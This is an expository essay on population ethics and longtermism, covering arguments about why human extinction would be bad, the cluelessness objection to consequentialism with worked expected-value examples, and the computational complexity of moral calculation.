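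Many projects would also seem less worthwhile. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and even one discovered tomorrow would help people only until the asteroid arrived, so researchers might well lose motivation. Scheffler thinks the same is true of much political activism, construction and environmental work, and of having children. But researchers already work cheerfully on cures they don't expect to live to see, so the prospect of their own deaths doesn't undermine the work the way the prospect of everyone else's would. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

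The asteroid would also kill everyone we love, which could account for much of the dismay. Scheffler therefore adds a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more children are born. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex and art.

A novel is weak evidence of how people would behave. Scheffler calls his claims conjectures and doesn't say that everyone shares the attitudes he describes. Even if he is right about nearly everyone, his argument supports caring about a shorter future than the one longtermists have in mind. A cancer researcher needs there to be patients for some generations, but it is hard to believe the work would seem pointless if humanity had only a hundred thousand years left.

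In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) objects instead that Scheffler focuses entirely on preserving what people already value. On that view, each generation could be satisfied even if culture never changed again. Following a suggestion by Jonathan Bennett, Knutzen argues that extinction would be bad partly because it would interrupt things humanity has only begun. The species is about 300,000 years old, while relativity and quantum mechanics are about a century old. Knutzen thinks feeding everyone may be more important than launching another space probe, but the need to feed people is not a reason for people to exist, whereas the chance to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be.

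### Frick on additional lives and final value

Frick argues that if the reason to prevent extinction is that more happy people would live, then it shouldn't matter when they live. Many trillions of people living all at once before the species died out would be no worse than the same number living over a much longer period. Anyone who thinks something is lost in the first case must have another reason to value humanity's continuation. Frick's reason is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. People can respond to something's final value by cherishing and protecting it, which doesn't commit them to wanting more instances of it.

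Frick also defends the *intuition of neutrality*, the idea that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. He gives three reasons, which Beard and Kaczmarek discuss. The first is that parents seem to have strong reason not to create a child who would be miserable, but no reason to create a child just because it would be happy. The second is that officials who decide whether to make a road safer ignore the welfare of the descendants of the people a safer road would save. The third is that neutrality helps avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

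Beard and Kaczmarek have a better explanation of the road case, which is that nobody knows enough about those descendants to evaluate their lives. When people know what they are doing for the unborn, as with genetic screening meant to prevent disabilities, they routinely count the benefits. Neutrality also has a strange consequence if it covers only good lives. Suppose a thousand people are added to the world, 990 with good lives and ten with terrible ones. Only the terrible lives count, so the addition makes the world worse, even though almost everyone added is glad to be alive.

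Frick could probably give up neutrality without giving up final value, since someone could think both that happy lives make the world better and that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. Knutzen similarly treats unfinished business as something that may matter in addition to the welfare of future people.

### Jonas's imperative

Jonas thought older moral theories could not express what is wrong with ending humanity. Kant's test is whether someone can will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. Jonas saw no contradiction in the thought that humanity might one day end, or that present people might secure their happiness in a way that prevents later people from existing. This gap hadn't mattered while the effects of human action were small and local, but modern technology could affect the whole biosphere and the survival of the species.

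Jonas proposed a new imperative, and one of his four wordings is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it to public policy more than to private conduct, so it gives little guidance on one person's donation. It also doesn't depend on total happiness, since Jonas held that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, a view Fanciullo finds implausible. However, another of his wordings requires the permanence of "genuine human life", and he doesn't say how bad life could get before it stopped being genuine.

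Jonas thought that people's power to act had outgrown their ability to foresee the consequences, and that their ignorance was itself a reason for restraint. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he later turned this into a rule to give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*). He justified the rule on the ground that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

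Jonas's rule can conflict with maximising expected value. Suppose a technology has a 99.9% chance of doubling the value of the entire future and a 0.1% chance of ending it. Using it has 0.999 × 2 = 1.998 times the expected value of doing without it, so someone who maximises expected value would use it, but Jonas would forbid it. His rule also requires less information, because one only has to know that the disaster is a real possibility.

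That advantage disappears when there are prophecies of doom on both sides. A ban on some technology might leave humanity unable to stop an asteroid or a plague, and then nobody can apply the rule without comparing the probabilities. The rule also has an uncertain foundation. Jonas said that the duty to keep humanity going could have only a metaphysical ground, and Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, reports that he thought metaphysics was needed to get from what is to what ought to be. His metaphysics starts from the axiom that having purposes is better than having none. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas concedes that this "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. Most people probably have that preference, but Jonas offers little argument to persuade somebody who doesn't.

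### Whether extinction would wrong anybody

Contractualists can't easily use Frick's reason or Jonas's, because the Impersonalist Restriction excludes both. They need a person who could complain. According to the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Beard and Kaczmarek quote, only people who exist at some time can complain. If a principle allows people not to create a certain person, X, and they choose not to, X never exists and never bears any burden, so they owe nobody a justification. Extinction may still be wrong because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early.

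That is more than enough to condemn a nuclear war. But if everyone alive freely decided not to have children, it is hard to see who would be wronged. The last generation might find, as Scheffler argues, that much of its own work had lost its point, but it could hardly complain about a result it had unanimously chosen.

Beard and Kaczmarek agree that non-existence is not worse for X. Drawing on a late paper of Parfit's, they reply that existing can be good for X even if it isn't better for X than never existing. If X is alive and glad of it, X has received a benefit. If people can demand a justification for burdens, Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason they can't also demand one for withheld benefits. They add that a child whose life would be worse than nothing surely has an interest in not being created, so what a life would be like can matter even when the choice is whether anyone will live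 it. This comparison isn't decisive, because the miserable child will exist to complain, while the happy child who is never conceived will not.

Finneron-Burns also worries that if people could have a claim to exist, every principle would be open to rejection, since almost anything people do affects who will be born. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such claims could have less weight than those of people who already exist. They accept that these arguments would not force contractualists to change their view.

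Even if possible people have claims, contractualists would not agree with longtermists, because under the Individualist Restriction those claims still could not be added together.

### What humanity is, if it is more than its members

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns asks what people like Frick want to preserve, and describes cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives but something important seems to have ended. In one, the only survivors of a catastrophe are a man and a woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, which ends complex language, art and science. In a third, a world tyranny makes every life wretched. If humanity were just all living humans, it would have survived in each case. Frick himself imagines successive generations that don't know earlier ones existed, and thinks that much of what we mean by humanity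 would be lost.

One alternative is to identify humanity with what humans can do. Conscious machines that reasoned, made discoveries and flourished could then carry humanity on after the last human had died. Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that people should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with better lives. Finneron-Burns's definition excludes machines because it requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She thinks the bodies may matter because people feel kinship with their own species. But her definition also implies that humanity would be extinct under the tyranny, even if billions of people were alive and suffering. It would be more natural to say that humanity had survived in a terrible condition, and to treat flourishing as part of what makes humanity valuable rather than part of what it is.

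She also questions Frick's claim that one can cherish humanity without wanting more of it. People can protect the Great Sphinx without building another, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if someone keeps planting trees. Frick can accept this comparison, because a forester who replaces dead trees need not want a bigger forest. Similarly, final value could be a reason to have enough children without being a reason to have as many as possible. But the idea of final value does not determine how many are enough.

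If humanity is more than its members, its good can also conflict with theirs. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change. Deep cuts in consumption might help the species last longer, but they could in theory be severe enough to cause real suffering, and she is not sure whether the value of humanity could outweigh that suffering. A contractualist who accepts both of Scanlon's restrictions couldn't appeal to that value. They would have to justify the cuts to those who suffered from them by pointing to particular people, alive now or later, whom climate change would harm more.

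## The argument that nobody can know the long-run effects

Deep cuts in consumption would also change who is born, which makes it hard to point to those later people. Couples would meet in different places and conceive children on different nights, and after a few centuries hardly anyone alive would have existed without the cuts. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman objected to consequentialism on the grounds that this kind of fact leaves consequentialists with almost no idea which acts are right. He thought it applied to small acts as well as large policies.

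### From one birth to all later history

Suppose someone drives to the shops and delays a few other cars by a few seconds. One of the delayed drivers conceives a child that night, slightly later than they otherwise would have. A different sperm reaches the egg, so a different child is born, who will delay other people, make different friends and have different children. The change spreads quickly even by descent alone. If each person has two children, the number of descendants doubles every generation until family trees overlap, and 33 doublings turn one person into more than eight billion. At thirty years a generation, this takes just under a thousand years. Traffic, jobs and conversations spread the change much faster.

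MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) set out the argument roughly like this:

1. An act that changes who is born, or that helps to cause such an act, plausibly has enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts, such as saving a life, plainly change who is born. A very large number of trivial acts help to cause changes of this kind.
3. So all these acts have enormous untraceable effects, and the effects anyone can foresee are a "drop in the ocean".

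Consequentialists think all of an act's consequences, however distant, determine whether it was right. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with a story about Johann Kühberger, who directed music at the cathedral in Passau and reportedly said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences, and so did every event, however trivial, that brought Kühberger's parents together or led them to conceive him when they did.

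Lenman's complaint is mainly that long-run consequences can't guide our choices. He granted that the later effects of a rescue very plausibly matter. But Kühberger couldn't have used them to decide whether to jump in, and the boy's own life was only a tiny part of the total consequences. A contractualist avoids this difficulty because the drowning boy has a strong claim to help whatever happens later.

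Most moral theories give some weight to consequences, though. Greaves suggests, in the slides for a talk called *Cluelessness*, that the problem is therefore just as bad for other plausible theories. This seems too strong, because a theory that gives large weight to promises and to the claims of people nearby would still provide some guidance when the consequences are unclear.

In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. We can't rule out being deceived about everything, but that doesn't show that there is no world independent of our minds, and Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than the possibility of such deception. The comparison is good if the question is whether consequentialism is true. It is less reassuring to someone who wants advice,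 because most people see no real chance that they are dreaming their whole lives, whereas our acts almost certainly do change who is born.

### Whether there is a total to know

Lenman mostly took for granted that each act has some total effect that nobody can know, though he wondered in passing whether talk of vast alternative histories is "metaphysical nonsense on stilts". Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that such talk is more or less nonsense.

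Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If whether this was right depends on its actual consequences, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if you had gone to the pub. Hájek first assumes that some events are a matter of chance. Then there is no truth about whether a coin tossed after your visit to the pub would have landed heads, since it might have landed either way. Each later conception is also a matter of chance, so there is no truth about who would have lived or how happy they would have been.

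If nothing is a matter of chance, the difficulty is that "going to the pub" describes the act too loosely. The earlier dial machine, which doubles a number thirty times, has the same problem. "About 0.3" covers some settings that show heads and others that show tails, so it isn't true that the machine would have shown heads if the dial had been turned to about 0.3. A setting exact to ten decimal places would almost always determine the result, but nobody can turn a dial that precisely. Hájek calls this second problem *clumsiness*. Even if God told you the exact millisecond at which to enter the pub, you could not time your entry that precisely.

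Other philosophers hold that there is always a complete fact about what would have happened, even though nobody could discover it. On their view, Lenman's problem remains but Hájek's first one disappears. Hájek's most useful example works on either view. A psychopath considers building a device that will kill billions of people if a fair coin lands heads. Hájek denies that billions *would* die if the psychopath built it, because they might not. But there would be a 50% chance that they would die, which is enough to condemn the act. This is a reason to judge acts by probabilities, which is also the usual reply to Lenman.

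### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

According to this reply, we have no more reason to expect the untraceable effects of an act to be good than to be bad. Suppose a rescue saves one life, and its later effects are equally likely to save a million lives or to cost a million. Its expected value is

1 + ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000,000 = 1.

The rescue is worth one life in expectation, exactly as if it had no later effects.

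This works even if the effects do not actually cancel. Mogensen reports that Tyler Cowen and Dorsey make the stronger claim that the effects very likely do cancel in any comparison of two acts. That claim is doubtful. Suppose an act has a million separate later effects, each equally likely to save one life or to end one. The average effect will be close to zero, but the total will typically be hundreds of lives away from zero, and the chance that it is exactly zero is only about 1 in 1,250. With more effects, the total will typically be even further from zero.

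Lenman anticipated the reply about expected value and had several objections. One is that the reply needs a *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we list the possibilities. If we list the nets' effect on the later population as "larger" or "not larger", each gets a half, but if we list it as "larger", "the same" or "smaller", then "larger" gets a third.

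He also thought that the reason to save a life would be extremely weak compared with what is at stake. Suppose the later effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of a million lives. Then the chance that saving one life makes things better overall is about 50.00004%. That sounds like a poor reason to attempt a rescue, but an act can have the highest expected value even when it is unlikely to turn out best, like the one-in-ten chance of saving thirty children. Uncertainty about the rest of history also doesn't make a life worth any less to the person who has it.

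Joanna Burch-Brown replied in 2014, on statistical grounds, that Lenman was too pessimistic, because we have good reason to think that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. Similarly, a casino can't predict a single spin of the wheel but makes money over thousands of them. On the figures above, though, it would take about a trillion rescues for the lives saved to equal the typical size of the random effects, because the direct benefit grows with the number of rescues, while independent random effects grow only with its square root. The comparison also fails if every rescue pushes later history in the same unknown direction, because repeating the act doesn't average out that bias.

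### Simple and complex cases

Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* distinguishes these two situations. In *simple* cases, all we know about the later effects is that they will be large and could be good or bad. A rescue might cause the birth of a dictator in the year 3000, but letting someone drown might too, and we have no evidence that either is more likely to do so. Greaves thinks it is clearly reasonable to treat these possibilities as equally likely, even if no general principle of indifference is correct. Anyone who thought saving a stranger was more likely to cause distant genocides than to prevent them would need to explain why.

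In *complex* cases, we have specific reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-run effects than another, other specific reasons to expect worse ones, and no clear way to weigh the two. The malaria nets are a complex case, since even whether they increase the population is unclear. Mogensen reports that many studies find a fall in births large enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller one. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now reduces the population. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so it is hard to say which to believe.

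Even if we knew the effect on population, we would still have to decide whether it was good. A larger population can make development harder in the poorest countries and puts more strain on wildlife, but over long periods larger populations have produced more inventions. Any of this could slightly change the risk of human extinction. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, which is the lowest estimate Greaves and MacAskill use, a change of 10⁻¹⁴ in that risk matters as much as one child's life.

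These reasons don't come in matching pairs, so nothing justifies treating them as exactly balanced. Suppose the donor starts with a probability of one half that the later effects are good, and then finds another study suggesting that larger populations are more inventive. The probability should presumably rise, but it is hard to see why it was exactly one half to begin with.

Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that Greaves's division fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Purely simple cases are certainly hard to find. Helping someone across a road may encourage onlookers to be kind, which is a specific reason to expect good effects, but it may also hold up traffic and waste fuel. Both effects are tiny, but the case of the nets was complex because of tiny systematic effects on a very long future. A defender of Greaves could accept that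 most cases are mixed and still use symmetry for the part that depends on who happens to be born. That would deal with Lenman's dictators but leave most decisions at least somewhat complex.

### A range of probabilities

When evidence conflicts like this, some philosophers think it is wrong to settle on a single probability. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is a third. The probability of drawing black could reasonably be anything from zero to two thirds, and choosing one number would suggest knowledge that nobody has. *Imprecise probabilities* represent this uncertainty by a set of probability assignments, which we can call admissible.

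Mogensen applies this to a choice between nets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a US charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, more than saving a child's life with nets, so the choice looks easy if only the direct effects count.

Now include the later effects of the nets, with invented numbers. A gift of nets saves one child, and its later effects are worth either a gain or a loss of 1,000 lives. The wish is worth a hundredth of a life and, to keep things simple, has no later effects. If *p* is the probability that the nets' later effects are good, the nets have an expected value of

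1 + 1000*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) = 2000*p* − 999.

Suppose the evidence makes every value of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 admissible. At the two ends of the range, the expected values in lives are:

| Probability of good later effects | Nets | Wish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −199 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 201 | 0.01 |

Neither gift is better on every admissible assignment. A donor who was sure that *p* was exactly 0.5 would choose the nets, which would then be worth one life. But the nets do worse than the wish if *p* is below about 0.4995, so the donor would need to know *p* to within a twentieth of a percentage point. Making the nets more effective hardly helps. If they saved ten children for the same money, the figures would be −190 and 210, and neither gift would be better on every assignment.

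This depends on the range being wide enough, and nobody has a good theory of how wide it should be. Roger White suggested that it should include every chance that the evidence leaves open. Mogensen describes a counterexample from James Joyce. You draw a coin from an urn in which each biased coin has a partner with exactly the opposite bias. The coin could have any bias, yet the probability of heads is clearly a half. Symmetrical evidence can therefore justify an exact probability, as Greaves thinks it does in simple cases, but the evidence about nets isn't symmetrical in this way.

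### Maximality

Someone with imprecise probabilities can't just maximise expected value, because each act has many expected values. Mogensen's argument uses the *maximality rule*, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible assignment. The rule permits both gifts in the table. Mogensen concludes that a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the nets to the wish. (Such a donor need not prefer the wish either.)

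He admits that maximality has awkward results. One comes from a problem Adam Elga devised. You will be offered two bets in quick succession on some event. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does, and the second has the payoffs reversed. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if the probability of the event could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet taken alone could be worth anything from −$2.50 to $7.50. Maximality therefore permits you to turn down the first bet and then the second, which leaves you with nothing.

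The alternatives to maximality also have problems. One rule permits only acts with the highest expected value on at least one admissible assignment. It is stricter than maximality when there are three or more options, but gives the same answer when there are only two, as in the table. Another rule is to choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. It would *require* the donor to choose the wish, since 0.01 is more than −199, and Mogensen finds a rule this pessimistic far too restrictive. He knows of nothing better overall than maximality, so he can't rule it out, but he doesn't claim that it is correct.

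Mogensen also can't prove that a reasonable person's range must include probability assignments on which the wish does better. He relies on the intuition that our evidence about the distant future is poor enough to require this, and thinks people who deny it have the burden of proof. Greaves and MacAskill deny something close to it, since they don't think any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for acting to improve the far future. Mogensen's argument seems stronger for the nets, because the studies really do conflict and the required precision is so high. It is less clear that his argument works for spending that aims directly at preventing extinction, because the intended long-run effect at least has an obvious direction. Mogensen worries that we lack good evidence that such spending works.

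### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far the donor could list the possible outcomes but not assign probabilities to them. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks even the ability to list them is too much to assume. He developed what he calls the unawareness argument in a series of posts in 2025. People are *unaware* of an outcome if they have never thought of it, or if they understand it only in broad terms, such as "humanity settles other planets", which covers both wonderful and terrible futures.

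DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises:

- **Normative.** To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, it isn't enough that the act seems good as a rule of thumb. You must in some sense expect that an ideal version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- **Conceptual.** If you understand the consequences too coarsely, you have no basis for expecting the ideal version of yourself to rank either act above the other, or to rank them equally.
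- **Empirical.** Everyone's understanding of the total consequences is that coarse, for any pair of acts.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other because of its total consequences. DiGiovanni applies this to preventing extinction as well as to donating malaria nets. Part of his evidence is that people who try to do the most good keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions, which suggests there are more to find.

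Greaves and MacAskill had already considered a version of this worry. They imagine altruists in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. These people would not have thought of the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill still think unawareness is much like ordinary ignorance. In their view, we can put everything we haven't thought of into one catch-all possibility, give it a probability and a value, and do the best we can.

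But it is hard to say what would settle the value of the catch-all, which covers every outcome we haven't thought of. Suppose there is a 90% chance that things go in some way we have thought of, in which case an act is worth one life, and a 10% chance that they don't. If the catch-all has value *v*, the act's expected value is 0.9 + 0.1*v*, which is negative when *v* is below −9. The donor would have to judge whether the unimagined consequences are worse than losing nine lives.

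The natural suggestion is to set *v* at zero, assuming that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consideration should change our beliefs about the ones we haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry between good and bad. Arepo disagreed in a comment on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), which announced an essay competition about the argument. Arepo said we can use zero until we learn something, and update then. That seems a fair reply to this point, since an estimate isn't mistaken just because new information will change it. But DiGiovanni also makes a better point, that we already have some information about what we are missing. For example, people may tend to notice the possibilities they find interesting, and it is unclear which way that biases them.

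### Critiques of the unawareness argument

The competition attracted 76 essays in August 2026. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000, and the winning essays did not significantly change their minds. (DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and Mogensen another, so this is not very strong evidence that the argument is sound.)

Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument about choosing at random. We can see how it works by adding a third charity to the table. It also saves one child, but its later effects are the reverse of the nets', so it gains 1,000 lives when they lose 1,000. Its expected value is 1001 − 2000*p*. If the donor tosses a fair coin to choose between this charity and the nets, the expected value is

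½(2000*p* − 999) + ½(1001 − 2000*p*) = 1,

whatever *p* is. The coin toss therefore beats the wish on every admissible assignment, and DiGiovanni's conclusion that no act is ever preferable to another is false in this case. Under standard assumptions the result is general. If an act doesn't have the highest expected value on any admissible assignment, some random mixture of the other acts beats it on all of them.

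Thornley thinks we can often recognise such acts by comparing them with slight variations. For example, a $5 gift to Make-A-Wish is unlikely to be better than both a $4.99 gift and a $5.01 gift. The same is true of a $5 gift for nets, so the test is more useful for deciding how much to give than where to give it. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, called the argument "really neat" but doubted that it requires anyone to prefer the coin toss. Once the coin has landed and picked the nets, the donor must again compare nets with a wish, and still has no preference between them. Thornley also recommends choosing an act that is best on at least one assignment. Clifton considers this very weak support for choosing an act, because the same act may be terrible on another assignment.

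In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding objects that maximality is all-or-nothing. If a thousand admissible assignments favour the nets and one favours the wish, the rule treats the two gifts as it would if the assignments were evenly split. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One of his proposals divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected values by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the table, the nets have a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 200, and the wish has a midpoint of 0.01 and no width. The nets are therefore preferable to a degree of 0.99/200, or about 0.005. A degree above 1 would mean that the ranges don't overlap.

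This gives the nets a slight advantage, but Clifton doubts that anyone's range has precise enough limits for the method to work. In this example, if *p* can go up to only 0.59 instead of 0.6, the midpoint for the nets falls to −9 and the wish ranks higher. Since no evidence could show a donor whether the range should end at 0.59 or 0.6, the formula doesn't help much with this choice. It would be more useful where the two ranges barely overlap.

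Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* asks where our understanding becomes too coarse to support a comparison. People choose jobs and schools without foreseeing everything that could happen, and nobody thinks such choices are baseless. DiGiovanni answers that our understanding is too coarse when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A parent comparing two schools has a fair idea of how schools affect children and can see how earlier pupils turned out, but nobody has records of how earlier charitable gifts affected the next million years. This line is sensible, but it makes the empirical premise a matter of judgement, and the premise has to hold for *every* pair of acts. Buhler thinks it fails in at least some contrived situations.

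Other entries accepted more of the argument and looked for a way to act anyway. One approach is *bracketing*, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about. Another, used in *The Learning Trap*, is to simulate clueless agents and see how they fare. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* starts from the simpler idea that if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one act over another, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni objects that someone who is clueless about total consequences can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, and these may favour different acts from a best guess about the far future.

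That answer also affects the reply to the most direct objection, that some acts are obviously better than others for the world as a whole. Hájek treats it as a platitude that donating to Oxfam is morally better than going on a killing spree. DiGiovanni can agree that the killing spree is wrong, because compassion and ordinary moral rules condemn it. But he has to deny that anyone is justified in thinking it would make the world worse in expectation, once all the later consequences count. He argues that we can't directly perceive how the total consequences compare, so our confidence about them can be no better than our grounds for predicting them. Many people will be surer that the killing spree is worse for the world than of any of his three premises, and they could reasonably reject one without being able to say which.

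## The argument that the calculation is too large for any computer

DiGiovanni's first premise refers to an ideal version of the donor who can add up all the consequences of every act. Nobody expects a real person to do this, and Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, argues that for many moral problems no computer could either, even if it had the facts. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), he turns a series of these problems into exact tasks and works out how fast the amount of computation grows as the problems get larger.

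### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Suppose a method needs n² steps for n items. Ten items take 100 steps and sixty take 3,600. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about a thousand for ten items and over 10¹⁸ for sixty, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second more than 36 years. Computer scientists call growth like n² or n³ *polynomial* and growth like 2ⁿ *exponential*. With a computer a thousand times faster, the first method could handle about thirty times as many items in the same time, but the second only ten more.

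A problem is usually called tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise. Stenseke uses several finer classes:

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains those where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether any selection of the numbers on the list machine gives a certain total, since it is easy to add up a selection that somebody proposes.
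- **NP-hard** problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **Undecidable** problems are those for which no method gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems might be intractable even if P and NP are the same.

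### Choosing with a perfect oracle

Stenseke begins by giving the computer an *oracle*, which returns the total value of any course of action in a single step. This removes all the uncertainty Lenman describes. If the donor has n possible acts and will do exactly one, the computer queries the oracle n times and picks the act with the highest value.

But people do more than one thing, so suppose the donor can pay for any combination of n projects. If the effects simply added up, n questions would still be enough, because the donor could fund every project with a positive value. Often they don't. To use invented numbers, nets might be worth 10 on their own and indoor spraying 8, but only 6 together, because the extra insecticide breeds resistant mosquitoes. A donor who funded everything that was good on its own would then do worse than one who bought only the nets.

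With n projects, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of at least one project. If any combination could have any value, the computer would have to look up the value of every one, because any it left out might be the best. This would be true even if P equalled NP.

The order of the projects can also matter. Training health workers before the nets arrive may do more good than training them afterwards. With four projects there are 4 sequences of one project, 12 of two, 24 of three and 24 of four, which makes 64. For *n* projects, the number of sequences is about 2.7 times *n factorial* (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *n*).

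| Possible acts | Questions to find the best single act | Best combination | Best sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that answered a billion questions a second would take about 210 years to find the best sequence of up to twenty acts. The number of possible plans stays small if each plan is limited to a few acts. With a hundred projects and a limit of two, there are only 5,050 combinations and 10,000 sequences. This may describe the choices of a donor with a few thousand dollars fairly well, but not those of a government.

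The assumption that any combination could have any value is also extreme, since most projects interact with only a few others. But finding the best combination is NP-hard even if projects interact only in pairs. In that case, the answers to 5,050 questions, one for each project and each pair, would be enough to work out the value of any combination of a hundred projects by addition. As with the list machine, the donor would have all the facts but too many selections to try.

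### Why the number of people is not the main difficulty

The size of humanity adds little to the difficulty of the calculation, as Stenseke's discussion of the Golden Rule shows. Suppose you have two possible acts and five preferences, and you check whether each act would satisfy each preference if somebody did it to you. That takes ten steps. Other people may want different things, so you could check the acts against everyone's preferences instead. With eight billion people who have five preferences each, this takes 2 × 5 × 8 billion = 80 billion steps.

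A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish in 80 seconds. If the population doubled, it would need 160 seconds. Even for the 10²⁴ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the calculation would take 10²⁵ steps, which the fastest supercomputers, at roughly 10¹⁸ steps a second, could do in about four months. Nobody knows what people will prefer a million years from now, but this missing information doesn't make the calculation too long.

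Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality* (2026), reach a similar result with a model in which people affect one another. The computation needed to follow one course of action is proportional to the number of time steps multiplied by the total number of people and links between them. If all eight billion people directly affected each other, there would be about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ links. The same supercomputer could process them in about half a minute per time step.

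The work can grow exponentially when the computer has to compare courses of action. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences. A town council deciding which of sixty interacting projects to carry out has more than 10¹⁸ combinations to consider, whatever the town's population.

### Working out what would happen

Without the oracle, the computer has to calculate how likely each outcome is. A common tool for this is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which the probability of each event depends on its direct causes. Stenseke draws one with eight yes-or-no facts about a runaway trolley, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls the lever. Listing the probability of every combination of these facts would take 255 numbers, but the network needs only 22.

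Calculating with the network can be much harder than writing it down. To find the probability of one event, the obvious method adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of the others, and each added event doubles the number of combinations. If the events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before it, the computer can work along the chain instead, and a chain twice as long takes only twice as much work. A tangled network may not allow this shortcut, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation is NP-hard for networks in general.

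We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. In this network, a coin toss determines whether each statement in the puzzle is true, and a final event happens only if the statements meet all the puzzle's conditions. The final event has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A quick method for calculating probabilities would therefore let us quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which was the first problem proved to be NP-complete.

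Even a rough estimate can be hard for the donor to compute. If the puzzle has a thousand statements and one solution, the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a useful estimate has to distinguish this from zero. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard in general. Their result covers probabilities given evidence, such as the probability that nets have reduced births in a district, given its clinics' reports. The philosopher David Kinney has based an objection to longtermism on hardness results of this kind.

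If there is no evidence to take into account, the computer can simulate the network many times and count how often an outcome occurs. This works well for common outcomes but hardly helps with tiny changes in the risk of extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $4,000 on preventing pandemics lowers a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Detecting such a small difference would take something like 10²⁴ independent simulations of the next century.

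### Planning without seeing everything

A donor may decide only once, but a health ministry decides every year, using incomplete reports about what happened before. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The world is in one of several states, which the ministry can't see directly. Each act changes the probabilities of the next state and earns some reward, and each state makes some reports more likely than others. The ministry needs a plan for what to do after every possible series of reports.

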